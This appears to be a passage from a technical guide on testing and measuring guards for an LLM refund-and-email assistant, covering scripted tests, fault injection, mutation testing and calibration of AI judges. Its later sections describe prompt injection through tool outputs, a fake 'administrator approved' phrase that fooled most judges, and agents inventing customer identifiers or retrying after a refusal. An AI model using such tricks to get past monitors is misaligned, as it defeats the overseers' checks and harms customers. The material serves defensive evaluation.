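| one customer's cap for one day | a customer-service employee | a manager, above 300 euros |
| the general cap of 200 euros | a manager | the finance department |
| the list of tools and the gate's code | a developer | another developer |
| the quota at the payment provider | the finance department | a manager |

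Requiring a second person to approve a change follows what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. Deceiving one person is then not enough to get the change through. Only changes that loosen the guard should need a second approval. If refunds start going out by mistake on a Sunday night, a single employee should be able to set the cap to zero. The refund service should apply the new cap to the next request, including requests from runs that started before the change.

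## Testing the guard with scripted failures

Tests of a guard should replace the language model with a scripted model, which returns replies the developer has prepared. The guard has to work for every possible reply, but a real model rarely writes the replies that trigger it. In the earlier example, only 20 of 10,000 successful runs needed more than 12 model calls. A developer testing with ordinary requests would therefore see the limit end a run about once in 500 tries, while a script reaches the limit every time.

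Many projects leave much of the code that handles model output untested. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents. On average, these tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on a model's replies, such as code that parses tool calls or chooses the next step. The share ranged from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. The researchers then built a tool that writes tests for this code, and those tests detected 43 of 250 known bugs, compared with 2 for the best competing tool. Their tool also found 88 previously unknown bugs.

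### Writing a script that can't run out

LangChain's *Unit testing* describes `GenericFakeChatModel`, a fake model for Python that takes an iterator of replies, which can contain tool calls, and returns one reply per call. A simpler fake model, `FakeListChatModel`, repeats its list when it reaches the end, but it takes only text, so it never requests a tool.

Suppose a developer tests the limit of 12 model calls with a script of 12 tool calls. The thirteenth call fails because the script has run out, so the run ends whether or not the guard works. A test that checks only whether the run ended would pass with the guard removed. The script therefore has to be endless:

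```python
class ScriptedModel(GenericFakeChatModel):
    def bind_tools(self, tools, **kwargs):
        return self

def endless_lookups():
    for n in itertools.count():
        yield AIMessage(content="", tool_calls=[
            ToolCall(name="lookup_order",
                     args={"order": "1182"}, id=f"call_{n}")
        ])

model = ScriptedModel(messages=endless_lookups())
```

The subclass is necessary because LangChain's ready-made agent calls `bind_tools`, which the fake model lacks. The script builds a new message each time because LangGraph's message list replaces an existing message when a new one has the same ID.

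For JavaScript, LangChain's *unit testing* page describes `fakeModel`, which can raise an error at a chosen call or at every call. `fakeModel` also records the messages it receives in each call, so a test can check that the guard asked for a closing answer before the eleventh call.

Each test needs a new graph and checkpointer, as LangChain's *Test* recommends, or one test's saved state could affect the next. A developer can also call a single node directly, which works well for testing the wording of `close`. But a direct call skips the edges and the checkpointer, so it is a poor test of the guard, whose check on model calls is in the routing functions.

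To test the twelfth call without running the first eleven, the developer can set the count in a test ledger to 11 and use LangGraph's `update_state` to place the run just after `tools`.

### Scripts and expected stops

The scripts below test the refund assistant with its staged stop. They assume that the `model` node gives up after three empty replies and that the restart script starts a failed run up to five times.

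| Script | Expected stop | Observable result |
|---|---|---|
| always requests `lookup_order` | `close` after 12 model calls | 12 model requests, 10 lookups |
| alternates between `lookup_order` and `send_email` | `close` after 12 model calls | 5 lookups, 5 emails |
| drafts answers that a scripted reviewer always rejects | `close` after 12 model calls | 6 drafts, 6 reviews, the prepared message |
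| requests 50 refunds of 10 euros in one reply, then answers | the gate refuses 47 refunds, and the run ends normally | 3 payments, 50 tool results |
| returns nothing | `close` after 3 empty replies | 3 model requests |
| never returns | the supervisor kills the process | no process left, a case for an employee |
| raises an error on every call | the complaint's budget runs out | 12 model requests across all restarts |
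| writes 0 to `llm_calls` after every lookup | `close` after 12 model calls | 12 model requests |
| requests tools again whenever the test resumes the run | the complaint's budget runs out | 12 model requests in total |

The first script takes 25 supersteps: twelve rounds of `model` and `tools`, then `close`. The maximum of 23 given for the staged stop assumed that the model would write an answer once its tools were gone. In this script, the model is asked to answer but makes two more tool calls, which the guard has to refuse. The two extra supersteps make no difference under a limit of 200, but a recursion limit of exactly 23 would have produced an error instead of the prepared message.

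In the second script, the guard enforces every rule the shop set, but the customer still gets five emails. The shop probably wants to add a limit on emails.

In the fourth script, each refund must be for a different item. If all 50 are for the same item, they share one idempotency key, so the provider pays once and the test never reaches the cap. LangChain also tests its tool-call limiter with a scripted model, which requests three searches and two calculations at once under a limit of one search. One search and both calculations should run.

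The script that never returns needs two variants. One waits in a way Python can cancel, and the other blocks the whole process, so only the supervisor's SIGKILL can end it. The test can shorten the ten-minute limit to two seconds. It also needs its own timeout, outside the process under test, so that it fails instead of hanging if the supervisor is broken.

The script that always raises an error could make 15 model requests, with three attempts in each of five runs. The budget of 12 requests per complaint has to stop it before the fifth run makes a request. A guard that counts only successful calls won't stop it.

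The last script checks whether a stop still holds after the run is resumed. A reply in nirgi's forum thread shows how to continue after a recursion error by invoking the same graph thread with no new input and a limit of 200 instead of 50. The test can set a recursion limit of 10, wait for the error, and resume with 200. The two runs together should still make only 12 model requests.

### Counting payments at the payment service

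The tests should use a fake payment service that keeps its own list of payments, and count refunds from that list, because the assistant may report a refund that never happened and the shop's ledger may be missing a refund that was made.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, used this method to test how an agent's tool calls survive crashes. Xu replayed 96 recorded model replies while interrupting the program at chosen points, and counted the effects in a database separate from the program's own ledger. The full system reserved each action in a ledger, gave it an idempotency key, and asked the target what had happened after a crash, a step known as reconciliation. The results were the same on Windows and Linux:

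| Version | Repeated effects after a crash or repeated request | Outcome unclear after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| three simpler versions, each | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| full system without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

The middle row matters most for the refund assistant. A test that checks only for double payments would pass this version, even though the version never determined whether any of the interrupted actions had succeeded. The shop's tests should run the cleanup job after each crash and check that it resolves the refund or opens a case.

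The full system was more reliable but handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so failures in writing that record left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu built both the system and the target it was tested against, and used only 24 constructed cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about other systems, though the test method is easy to copy.

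### Making the guard itself fail

The guard's own failures need tests as well, because they rarely happen during development:

| Failure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| the ledger is unreachable | the payment service receives no request |
| the process dies after reserving, before sending | no payment, and the reservation still counts |
| the process dies after the payment, before recording it | one payment, even after a restart; the cleanup job records it |
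| the provider's response gets lost | one payment, and the model receives "unknown" |
| the clock jumps an hour back | the run still ends after ten minutes |
| the clock jumps to the next day | the gate refuses refunds until someone has checked the clock |

The test has to kill the process to simulate a crash. Raising an exception doesn't simulate one, because the gate catches exceptions and returns "unknown", while a dead process returns nothing. The test also has to keep its ledger and checkpoints on disk, since an in-memory checkpointer is lost when the process dies.

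The clock tests would catch a weakness in the time limit from nirgi's thread. That limit relies on the computer's current time, so if the clock goes back an hour, a 30-second limit becomes an hour and 30 seconds. A monotonic clock, which never goes backwards, avoids this within one process, and the time stored for each complaint covers restarts.

The daily cap needs the actual date, which a monotonic clock doesn't provide. If the gate's clock jumps to tomorrow, every customer's 200-euro refund limit resets early. The gate can compare its clock with the database server's and refuse refunds if they differ by more than a minute.

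A developer can inject many of these faults without changing the graph. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) intercepts model and tool calls, and can delay them or make a tool appear to be missing. It also marks the fault in the trace, which makes a failed test easier to diagnose.

Faults should also follow different schedules. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its fault model on incidents from 1,774 repositories of tool servers and distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. A guard that stops after three failures in a row can miss intermittent faults. If every third lookup succeeds, the count never reaches three, and only the limit on model calls ends the run.

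### One below, at the limit, one above

Mistakes in a limit are often off by one, for example because someone wrote `>` instead of `>=`. Three tests per limit catch them:

| Limit | One below | At the limit | One above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 refunds per run | 2 requested, 2 paid | 3 requested, 3 paid | 4 requested, 3 paid |
| 200 euros per customer per day | total of 199.99: paid | total of 200.00: paid | total of 200.01: last refund refused |
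| 12 model calls per complaint | review approves on call 11: normal answer | review approves on call 12: normal answer | answer would need call 13: prepared message |

Testing at the limit matters as much as testing above it. A gate that allows only two refunds when the limit is three would never overspend, but it would deny customers a third refund they are entitled to.

Floating-point numbers can't represent most euro amounts that include cents exactly. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A gate that adds euros this way might refuse a refund that brings the total to exactly 200 euros, so it should count whole cents. The test should also reach 200 euros in several ways, such as one large refund, three small ones, or refunds in two different runs.

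### Random sequences of actions

Every script above tests a failure that somebody thought of. Property-based testing generates the cases instead, and the developer states what must be true in all of them. Hypothesis' *Stateful testing* explains how the Python library does this for sequences of actions. The developer defines the individual actions, and Hypothesis searches for a sequence that causes a failure.

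For the refund gate, this could look as follows:

```python
class RefundTest(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.shop = TestShop()    # real gate, fake payment service

    @rule(item=items, cents=amounts, run=runs)
    def refund(self, item, cents, run):
        self.shop.request_refund(item, cents, run)

    @rule()
    def lose_next_response(self):
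        self.shop.payments.lose_next_response()

    @rule()
    def clean_up(self):
        self.shop.run_cleanup_job()

    @invariant()
    def caps_hold(self):
        assert self.shop.payments.most_refunds_in_a_run() <= 3
        assert self.shop.payments.total_today() <= 20_000
```

Hypothesis runs the function marked as an invariant after every step. When the invariant fails, Hypothesis prints the sequence of steps as code that the developer can usually paste into an ordinary test, according to Hypothesis' *Stateful tests*. For example, a sequence of a lost response, a cleanup and three more refunds would expose a cleanup job that releases reservations too early.

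By default, Hypothesis tries 100 sequences of up to 50 steps. If the amounts can be anything up to 300 euros, few sequences will hit the cap exactly, so the developer should include values such as 19,999, 20,000 and 20,001 cents.

A gate that refuses every refund would also satisfy the invariant above, so the test must also check that permitted refunds go through. It can keep a plain list of past refunds, use it to work out whether the next one is allowed, and compare the result with the gate's decision.

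These steps run one at a time, so they can't expose the race between parallel refunds. To expose it, the test can start 50 refunds at once from separate threads. It should repeat this a few hundred times, since a gate without a lock may pass a run by luck.

### Breaking the guard on purpose

A test suite may pass only because it is too weak to catch faults. Mutation testing checks for this by putting a small fault into the program and running the tests again. If a test fails, it has "killed" the faulty version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the suite would probably miss a real bug of the same kind.

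Xiong and colleagues ran mutation testing on their ten agents with mutmut and StrykerJS. The developers' tests detected an average of 34% of the mutants in the code that depends on model output.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, changed the structure of workflows instead of individual lines of code. They made 1,084 mutants of ten workflows by removing tools, redirecting handoffs between agents and lifting restrictions. They compared several kinds of test suite, including one that only checks whether the agent completes its task. The best ordinary suite caught 56% of the mutants, judged by whether its tests detected a change in forbidden tool calls.

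The ordinary suites were worst at detecting a missing restriction, catching only 19% to 28% of these mutants. In one workflow, an agent for general questions must not change seat bookings. Most requests still work without that restriction, so tests made of normal requests usually still pass. In this experiment, the tool stayed unavailable even without the restriction, so the figures show how rarely the tests probed a restriction, not how often a forbidden action succeeded.

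A suite written to cover every agent, tool, restriction and handoff caught all the mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh treat this result as an upper bound because the mutants changed the same elements the suite was written to cover. The result still suggests that, for each rule, the shop should write at least one test that tries to break it.

The refund guard is small enough for a developer to create the important mutants by hand:

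| Fault | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| `issue_refund` pays without calling the gate | 50 refunds in one reply |
| `calls >= 12` becomes `calls > 12` | endless lookups, which now make 13 requests |
| `total + amount > 200` becomes `total + amount >= 200` | refund that brings the total to exactly 200 |
| an unreachable ledger means "allow" | refund while the ledger is down |
| the idempotency key contains the tool call's ID | a new run repeats the refund |
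| the reservation has no lock | 50 refunds from parallel threads |

A mutant that changes `calls >= 12` to `calls == 12` still stops the endless lookups, because the count goes up by one between checks. But if the `model` node retries an empty reply, the count can jump from 11 to 13 between two checks, and the guard never stops the run. To catch this mutant, the suite needs a script in which the twelfth call returns an empty reply.

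### Checking all 104 states

If a guard is small enough, a program can check every state the guard can be in, so random tests aren't needed. For one run of the refund assistant, the refund count can take 4 values (0 to 3), the model-call count can take 13 (0 to 12), and the status is either running or stopped. That makes 4 × 13 × 2 = 104 states.

In each state, the guard may have to handle a model call, a refund request or an order to stop. The test tries all 312 combinations:

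```python
for refunds, calls, running, event in product(
        range(4), range(13), (True, False),
        ("model call", "refund", "stop")):
    before = State(refunds, calls, running)
    after = guard.step(before, event)

    assert refunds <= after.refunds <= 3
    assert calls <= after.calls <= 12
    if not running:
        assert after == before
    elif event == "stop":
        assert not after.running
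    elif event == "model call":
        assert after.calls == calls + 1 or not after.running
    elif refunds < 3:
        assert after.refunds == refunds + 1
```

If every assertion holds, no sequence of these events, however long, can exceed a cap, because the run starts in one of the 104 states and every event leads to one of them. The 312 checks therefore cover all of the about 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 events. The test also proves that the run stops no later than the thirteenth attempt to call the model, because each attempt either raises the count or ends the run.

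The proof covers only `guard.step`. A second path to the payment provider would bypass the function, and two simultaneous requests might both read the same state. The enumeration also can't detect a limit entered incorrectly, such as three refunds when the shop meant to allow two.

The test also leaves out crashes, because it treats reserving and paying as a single event. The developer can add them by marking each of the three refunds as unused, requested or paid. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 13 × 2 = 702 states, which is still very few for a computer. The daily cap is easier to check separately. In whole euros, there are 201 possible totals and 200 permitted amounts, or 40,200 combinations.

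### Checking the graph with AgentProof

The enumeration relies on the graph calling the guard on every path. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentProof, a tool that checks paths without running the agent. The tool reads the graph from a LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK program and converts it to a common form in which each node has a type, such as model, tool, router or human.

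AgentProof then makes six checks:

- The run can reach every exit from the start.
- From every node the run can reach, it can also reach an exit.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- All edges that leave a router are conditional.
- The graph contains a human approval step, if the developer requires one.
- Every tool node declares its tools.

If a check fails, AgentProof can show a path that leads to the problem. In one example, a developer adds a node that drafts replies to normal emails but forgets to connect it to the node that sends replies. The path for urgent emails still works, so a test would reveal the mistake only if it used a normal email.

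A stricter version of the human check deletes all the approval nodes and looks for any remaining path to a sensitive tool. The shop could find paths to `issue_refund` that skip a gate node in the same way.

AgentProof can also check rules about order, such as "a review must follow each draft before the next one". It turns the rule into an automaton, like the monitors described earlier, and explores every combination of a graph node and an automaton state.

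Xavier and colleagues tried AgentProof on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had a structural defect, including two dead ends and one group of agents that passed control in a loop with no exit. Ten had no human approval step, although some were low-risk and arguably didn't need one. The check of ordering rules found a missing review that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow had not caught. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

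Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 workflows themselves and included known mistakes, so the results show that AgentProof can find such defects, not how common they are. AgentProof treats every conditional edge as possible, which can cause false alarms, and the researchers didn't measure how many. In LangGraph, it recognises a human approval step by looking for "human" in the node's name. It also can't account for changes to the graph during a run, and it would presumably miss a `Command` jump that doesn't appear in LangGraph's own drawing of the graph.

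The refund assistant would pass AgentProof's exit checks, because the run can reach END from `model`, `tools` and `review`. But the model can still request tools forever, since AgentProof checks only that a path to END exists. The search for unbounded loops described earlier checks whether a limit forces the run to take that path.

The rules about order can miss violations in graphs like this one, because the paper counts a visit to a tool node as using every tool declared there. The refund assistant keeps all three tools in one node, so each visit would count as both a refund and an email. The rule "after a refund, an email must follow before the next refund" would pass even if the model issued only refunds. Giving `issue_refund` its own node would solve this.

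### Acceptance criteria

A reviewer can ask the developer to demonstrate the following, and should reject the guard if any of them fails:

1. Every loop in the inventory has a script that repeats it endlessly, and the guard ends each run with the expected reason on record.
2. Every limit has tests one below, at and one above, with refunds counted at the fake payment service.
3. With the ledger unreachable, the payment service receives no requests.
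4. The test kills the process at each step between reserving and recording. Afterwards, no refund has been paid twice, and the cleanup job has resolved every reservation or opened a case for it.
5. A blocked process is gone within a few seconds of its deadline, and other customers' runs continue.
6. Restarting, resuming, raising the recursion limit or sending a new message gives a complaint no extra model calls.
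7. The ordinary kettle case still ends with one refund of 40 euros, one email and a normal answer.
8. At least one test fails when the reviewer removes a check or reverses a comparison. The reviewer should choose the places, because the developer will already have tried the obvious ones.
9. The tests run the whole graph with the settings and package versions used in production, and run again after every upgrade.

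Trials with real models come after this, since scripts can't show how often the guard gets in the way of normal work.

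## Measuring missed violations and false blocks on working agents

Once the scripted tests pass, the developer still has to measure how often the guard misses violations and how often it blocks normal work in realistic runs with a real model.

### Exact rules and judged rules

The 200-euro cap is an exact rule, because code can check from the ledger whether a refund breaks it. If the gate decides wrongly, the code has a bug or somebody specified the wrong rule, and fixing either one removes the error permanently.

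"Never email one customer's personal data to another" is a judged rule. Something has to decide whether a text contains personal data, usually a language model, and it will sometimes be wrong even if the code around it is perfect. Two rates describe these errors:

- The miss rate is the share of violating actions that the guard allows.
- The false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it refuses.

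Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 emails, 10 of which break the rule. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1.2%, the guard lets one bad email through and blocks about 120 good ones. A guard that allowed everything would classify 99.9% of these emails correctly, so overall accuracy is nearly useless here.

A judge usually gives each action a risk score, and the guard blocks scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that, for each miss rate, the information the judge receives determines the lowest possible false-block rate. Combining several judges can't get below that limit if they all work from the same information.

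More information can help if the judge can use it. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls from AgentDojo. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge reached only 56.1%, because it gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs.

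### What conformal calibration certifies

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold from known violations:

1. Collect *n* emails that break the rule, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose a target miss rate *t*.
3. Calculate (*n* + 1)*t*, round it down to a whole number *k*, and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score.
4. Block every email that scores at or above the threshold.

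With 99 emails and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. The next violating email is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the fifth-lowest is at most 5%. This holds for any judge, but a bad judge causes more false blocks.

If *k* is 0, the method blocks everything, which meets the target but is useless. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 violating examples. If a run can contain ten emails and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any miss in the run, the simplest method is to divide the target by ten, giving 0.5% per email. That needs at least 199 violating examples. Ray points out that calibrating on whole runs instead of single actions avoids this division.

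The guarantee assumes that the examples and future violations are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same mix and their order carries no information. A new model, a new prompt, or an attacker who learns what the judge flags can break this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across all violations, so a judge could meet its overall target by catching every card number while missing half of the medical details.

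### What 48 blocked attacks can show

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source interceptor that sends each tool call to a separate gateway before the call runs. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments and compares it with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as malicious database commands. It then checks the call against the operator's policies and allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review.

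The interceptor blocked all 48 attacks in the test. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation, which is negligible next to a model call that takes a second or more.

The 48 blocked attacks are weaker evidence than they look. If the true miss rate is *m* and the attacks are independent, the chance of no miss in 48 attempts is (1 − *m*)^48. Setting this to 5% gives:

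```
m = 1 - 0.05^(1/48) = about 6%
```

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 attacks without a miss.

The false-block rate is also lower per call than per job. In a job with 60 independent calls, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.988^60, or about 52%. That estimate is uncertain because 6 blocks in 500 calls are consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%, which would put the chance for 60 calls between 23% and 79%.

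These calculations still overstate what the attack test shows, because they treat the 48 attacks as a random sample of future ones. Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from documented techniques, which the interceptor's patterns also target. The set includes 11 database attacks, and a pattern that catches one will often catch similar ones, so the 48 attacks amount to fewer than 48 independent trials. A real attacker can also keep rewriting an attack until it works. The researchers acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants.

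The false blocks weren't independent either. All six were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, so the false block rate could range from zero to high enough to make an agent nearly unusable, depending on how often the agent writes such queries.

### Twenty-three judges on the same test

Ray compared 23 language models and dedicated safety classifiers as judges. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were an attacker's goals. Ray measured each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random violation above a random permitted item. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

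The judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Ray found no judge reliably better than the reference model, Gemma 2 9B, which scored 0.813. But the test could typically detect only differences of about 0.10 or more, so it doesn't show that the judges are equally good.

When calibrated to a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything, because half of the 35 violations were set aside for testing and too few were left for calibration. At a target of 10%, Gemma missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the permitted items, so a shop couldn't use it as a guard.

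The judges received only the text of each instruction, without the conversation or a tool call. An attacker's goal can look harmless without that context, so judges who saw more might do much better. These numbers are a poor guide to how any particular product will perform, but they show why a developer should ask for the false-block rate at a stated miss rate instead of an AUC.

A good result on one kind of violation may not carry over to another either. Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. It missed 15% of violations in a set of 60 labelled tool calls, with a false-block rate of 9%. It missed 46% of the attacker's goals from AgentDojo, with a false-block rate of 10%.

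### Adding a false approval

Ray then tested whether an attacker could use added text to stop the judges from blocking violations. The test added the same 16-token claim, that an administrator had already approved the action, to each of the 35 violations. The violations were otherwise unchanged, and the threshold stayed at 0.5.

The phrase raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test, a statistically clear increase. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive, although two Claude models missed fewer violations with the phrase than without it.

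An increase of that size would push the miss rate far above a 5% target set on ordinary violations. In principle, the developer can calibrate to a stricter target that leaves room for attacks, but that requires knowing the most any attack could raise the miss rate. Testing one phrase gives only a lower bound on that maximum. The 200-euro cap doesn't have this weakness, because the gate compares numbers from the ledger and ignores claims about approval.

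### Why old logs are not enough

A developer can easily estimate a new guard's false blocks on recorded actions by replaying past runs through it and counting what it would have blocked. But the agent in those runs never received a refusal, so the developer can't tell from the logs what it would have done after one.

Ray proves this with two simple systems that behave identically without a guard. In the shop, they could be two versions of the assistant that both try to email another customer's address. When the guard refuses, one version ends the run and the other writes a new email with the same address. Their old logs are the same and the judge is equally accurate on both, so it is impossible to determine from that data which version will be safe.

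Repeated attempts can also raise the chance that a violation gets through. If the judge misses 10% of violating emails and the assistant tries up to five versions, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, assuming independent errors. The old log would contain only the first attempt.

To measure the effect of blocking, Ray ran a small agent, Qwen2.5 7B, on AgentDojo tasks with attacks hidden in the tool results. Each setting covered the same 949 combinations of task and attack:

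| Guard | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The 3B judge clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The 7B judge's reduction could be due to chance. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, yet the 3B judge blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

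Ray also reran 389 of the combinations and compared them pair by pair. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those 5 as proof that blocking can redirect an agent into a different attack. They could also be ordinary variation, because the number of successful attacks on the unguarded agent changed from 45 to 38 between runs of the same 389 combinations. Running the unguarded agent twice on every task and comparing the results would show how much variation to expect.

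### Blocked actions and completed tasks

A guard can judge single actions well and still do little for whole tasks. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. The requests were harmless, but the researchers had changed files or settings so that an easy shortcut would do damage, such as overwriting unrelated work. The best guard classified 79.9% of 324 separate actions correctly.

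The agent completed 28 of 45 whole tasks (62.2%) safely both with and without that guard. The guard prevented a little damage by reducing unsafe completions from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). The difference corresponds to two runs that ended without completing the task.

Dantas and colleagues treat this gap as a central problem in their survey. They recommend judging guards by safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. They conclude from the τ-bench study mentioned earlier that guards reduce safe success because blocked agents look for other unsafe routes.

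The study itself gives less support for that conclusion. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded version, the same model planned each action, proposed it and checked it against the company's policy:

| Model and tasks | Safe success: no guard | Safe success: guard | Unsafe success: no guard | Unsafe success: guard |
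|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the guard, and adding the guard never lowered it. Rejections alone also made little difference to whether the agent finished. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The rate was 13.1% for runs with only tool errors and 7.7% for runs with both.

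The study's finding that the guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions is also hard to interpret. The paper defines this figure as a share of actions in one place and a share of runs in another. The figure comes from the GPT-OSS-20B retail tasks, where unsafe success barely changed. If the guard rejected three proposals in one turn, the system carried out the last one anyway, although this happened in only 28 runs.

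Many of the violations were invented customer details. In one unguarded run, a customer didn't want to share any identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system gave the agent access to an account. Because the run had no guard, the agent can't have been reacting to a refusal. Sah and colleagues suggest having code reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier tool result. That would turn a judged rule into an exact one, much as the refund gate does by taking the customer's identity from the login session.

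The guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though some of those tokens went to planning rather than checking. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in a narrow domain. The study is a good reason to measure completed tasks, but it is weak evidence that blocking makes agents less safe.

### Predicting violations before they happen

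Some violations develop over several steps, so a guard could act before the last step. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and leaving the kitchen are each fine alone, but the combination becomes dangerous with time.

ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it counts how often one situation leads to another. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

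In the shop, the facts could include whether the assistant has paid a refund, whether it has sent the confirmation email, and whether it has fewer than three model calls left. If only 70% of past runs in the same situation went on to send the email, a 90% threshold would trigger a reminder.

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun tested the method on simulated household tasks. The guard either stopped the run or added a warning to the model's prompt:

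| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stop prevented 38 unsafe runs per hundred but lost 49 completed tasks. Warnings prevented 27 and lost 12, a much better tradeoff if the shop can tolerate the remaining violations. It can't tolerate violations in payments, so exact caps should stay in place as a backstop. The survey reports a task completion rate of 80.4% with warnings, but the actual rate was 47.7%, which is 80.4% of the unguarded agent's rate.

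In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of every violation in the seven test scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violations. The earliest warning, 38.66 seconds ahead, required a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%.

The method can guarantee the accuracy of its probabilities if it has enough recorded runs. The researchers calculated that this takes at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household tasks, but they used 30 per scenario or task. The experiments therefore show that the predictions can be useful even without the formal guarantee. Even with more data, the guarantee wouldn't cover a fact that the developer left out of the model, such as an earlier promise to the customer.

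### First observe without blocking

A developer can start by letting the judge score actions without blocking any. The exact caps should stay on. If a missed violation would do real harm, the developer should run this stage in a test copy of the shop or have an employee approve each email before it is sent.

People then have to label some of the emails. Checking only those that the judge flagged would reveal false blocks but no misses. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 20,000 emails, and employees find that 60 of the 300 are violations. They also check a random 1,000 of the 19,700 unflagged emails and find 2 more:

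```
estimated missed violations = 19,700 * 2 / 1,000 = about 39
miss rate                   = 39 / (60 + 39)     = about 40%
false-block rate            = 240 / 19,901       = about 1.2%
```

The judge may have missed two-fifths of the violations, even though it seemed to have missed almost none. This figure is very rough, since 2 in 1,000 is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Checking more emails with scores just below the threshold would improve the estimate, as long as the calculation accounts for the uneven sampling.

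The developer should choose the threshold using one part of the labelled emails and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise the threshold may fit chance patterns in that sample, and the measured error rates will be too low.

### Then compare runs with the guard on and off

The next step is to run the same tasks with and without the guard, in a test shop that starts from the same data each time. The tasks should include ordinary complaints, unusual but legitimate requests, and attacks. Attack results should go in a separate table, because many easy attacks could hide the harm to ordinary customers.

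For each setting, the developer should report:

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| violations | count effects at the fake payment and email services, and have people label the emails without knowing which runs had the guard |
| tasks completed safely | check that the customer's problem is solved and no violation took effect |
| tasks completed with a violation | count these separately, since an ordinary success rate would include them |
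| runs cut short | record whether a refusal, a limit or an error ended the run |
| cost | include the judge's calls and the agent's repeated attempts |
| delay | give the median and the slowest 1%, with time spent waiting for a person listed separately |

The guard's own log can't supply the number of violations, because a violation it misses won't appear there.

Only pairs with different outcomes show an effect. If ten tasks differ and the guarded run is better in nine, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. For an eight-to-two split, the figure is about 11%, so the developer would need more runs. The developer should also run each task twice without the guard, to measure the variation that made Ray's five extra attacks hard to interpret.

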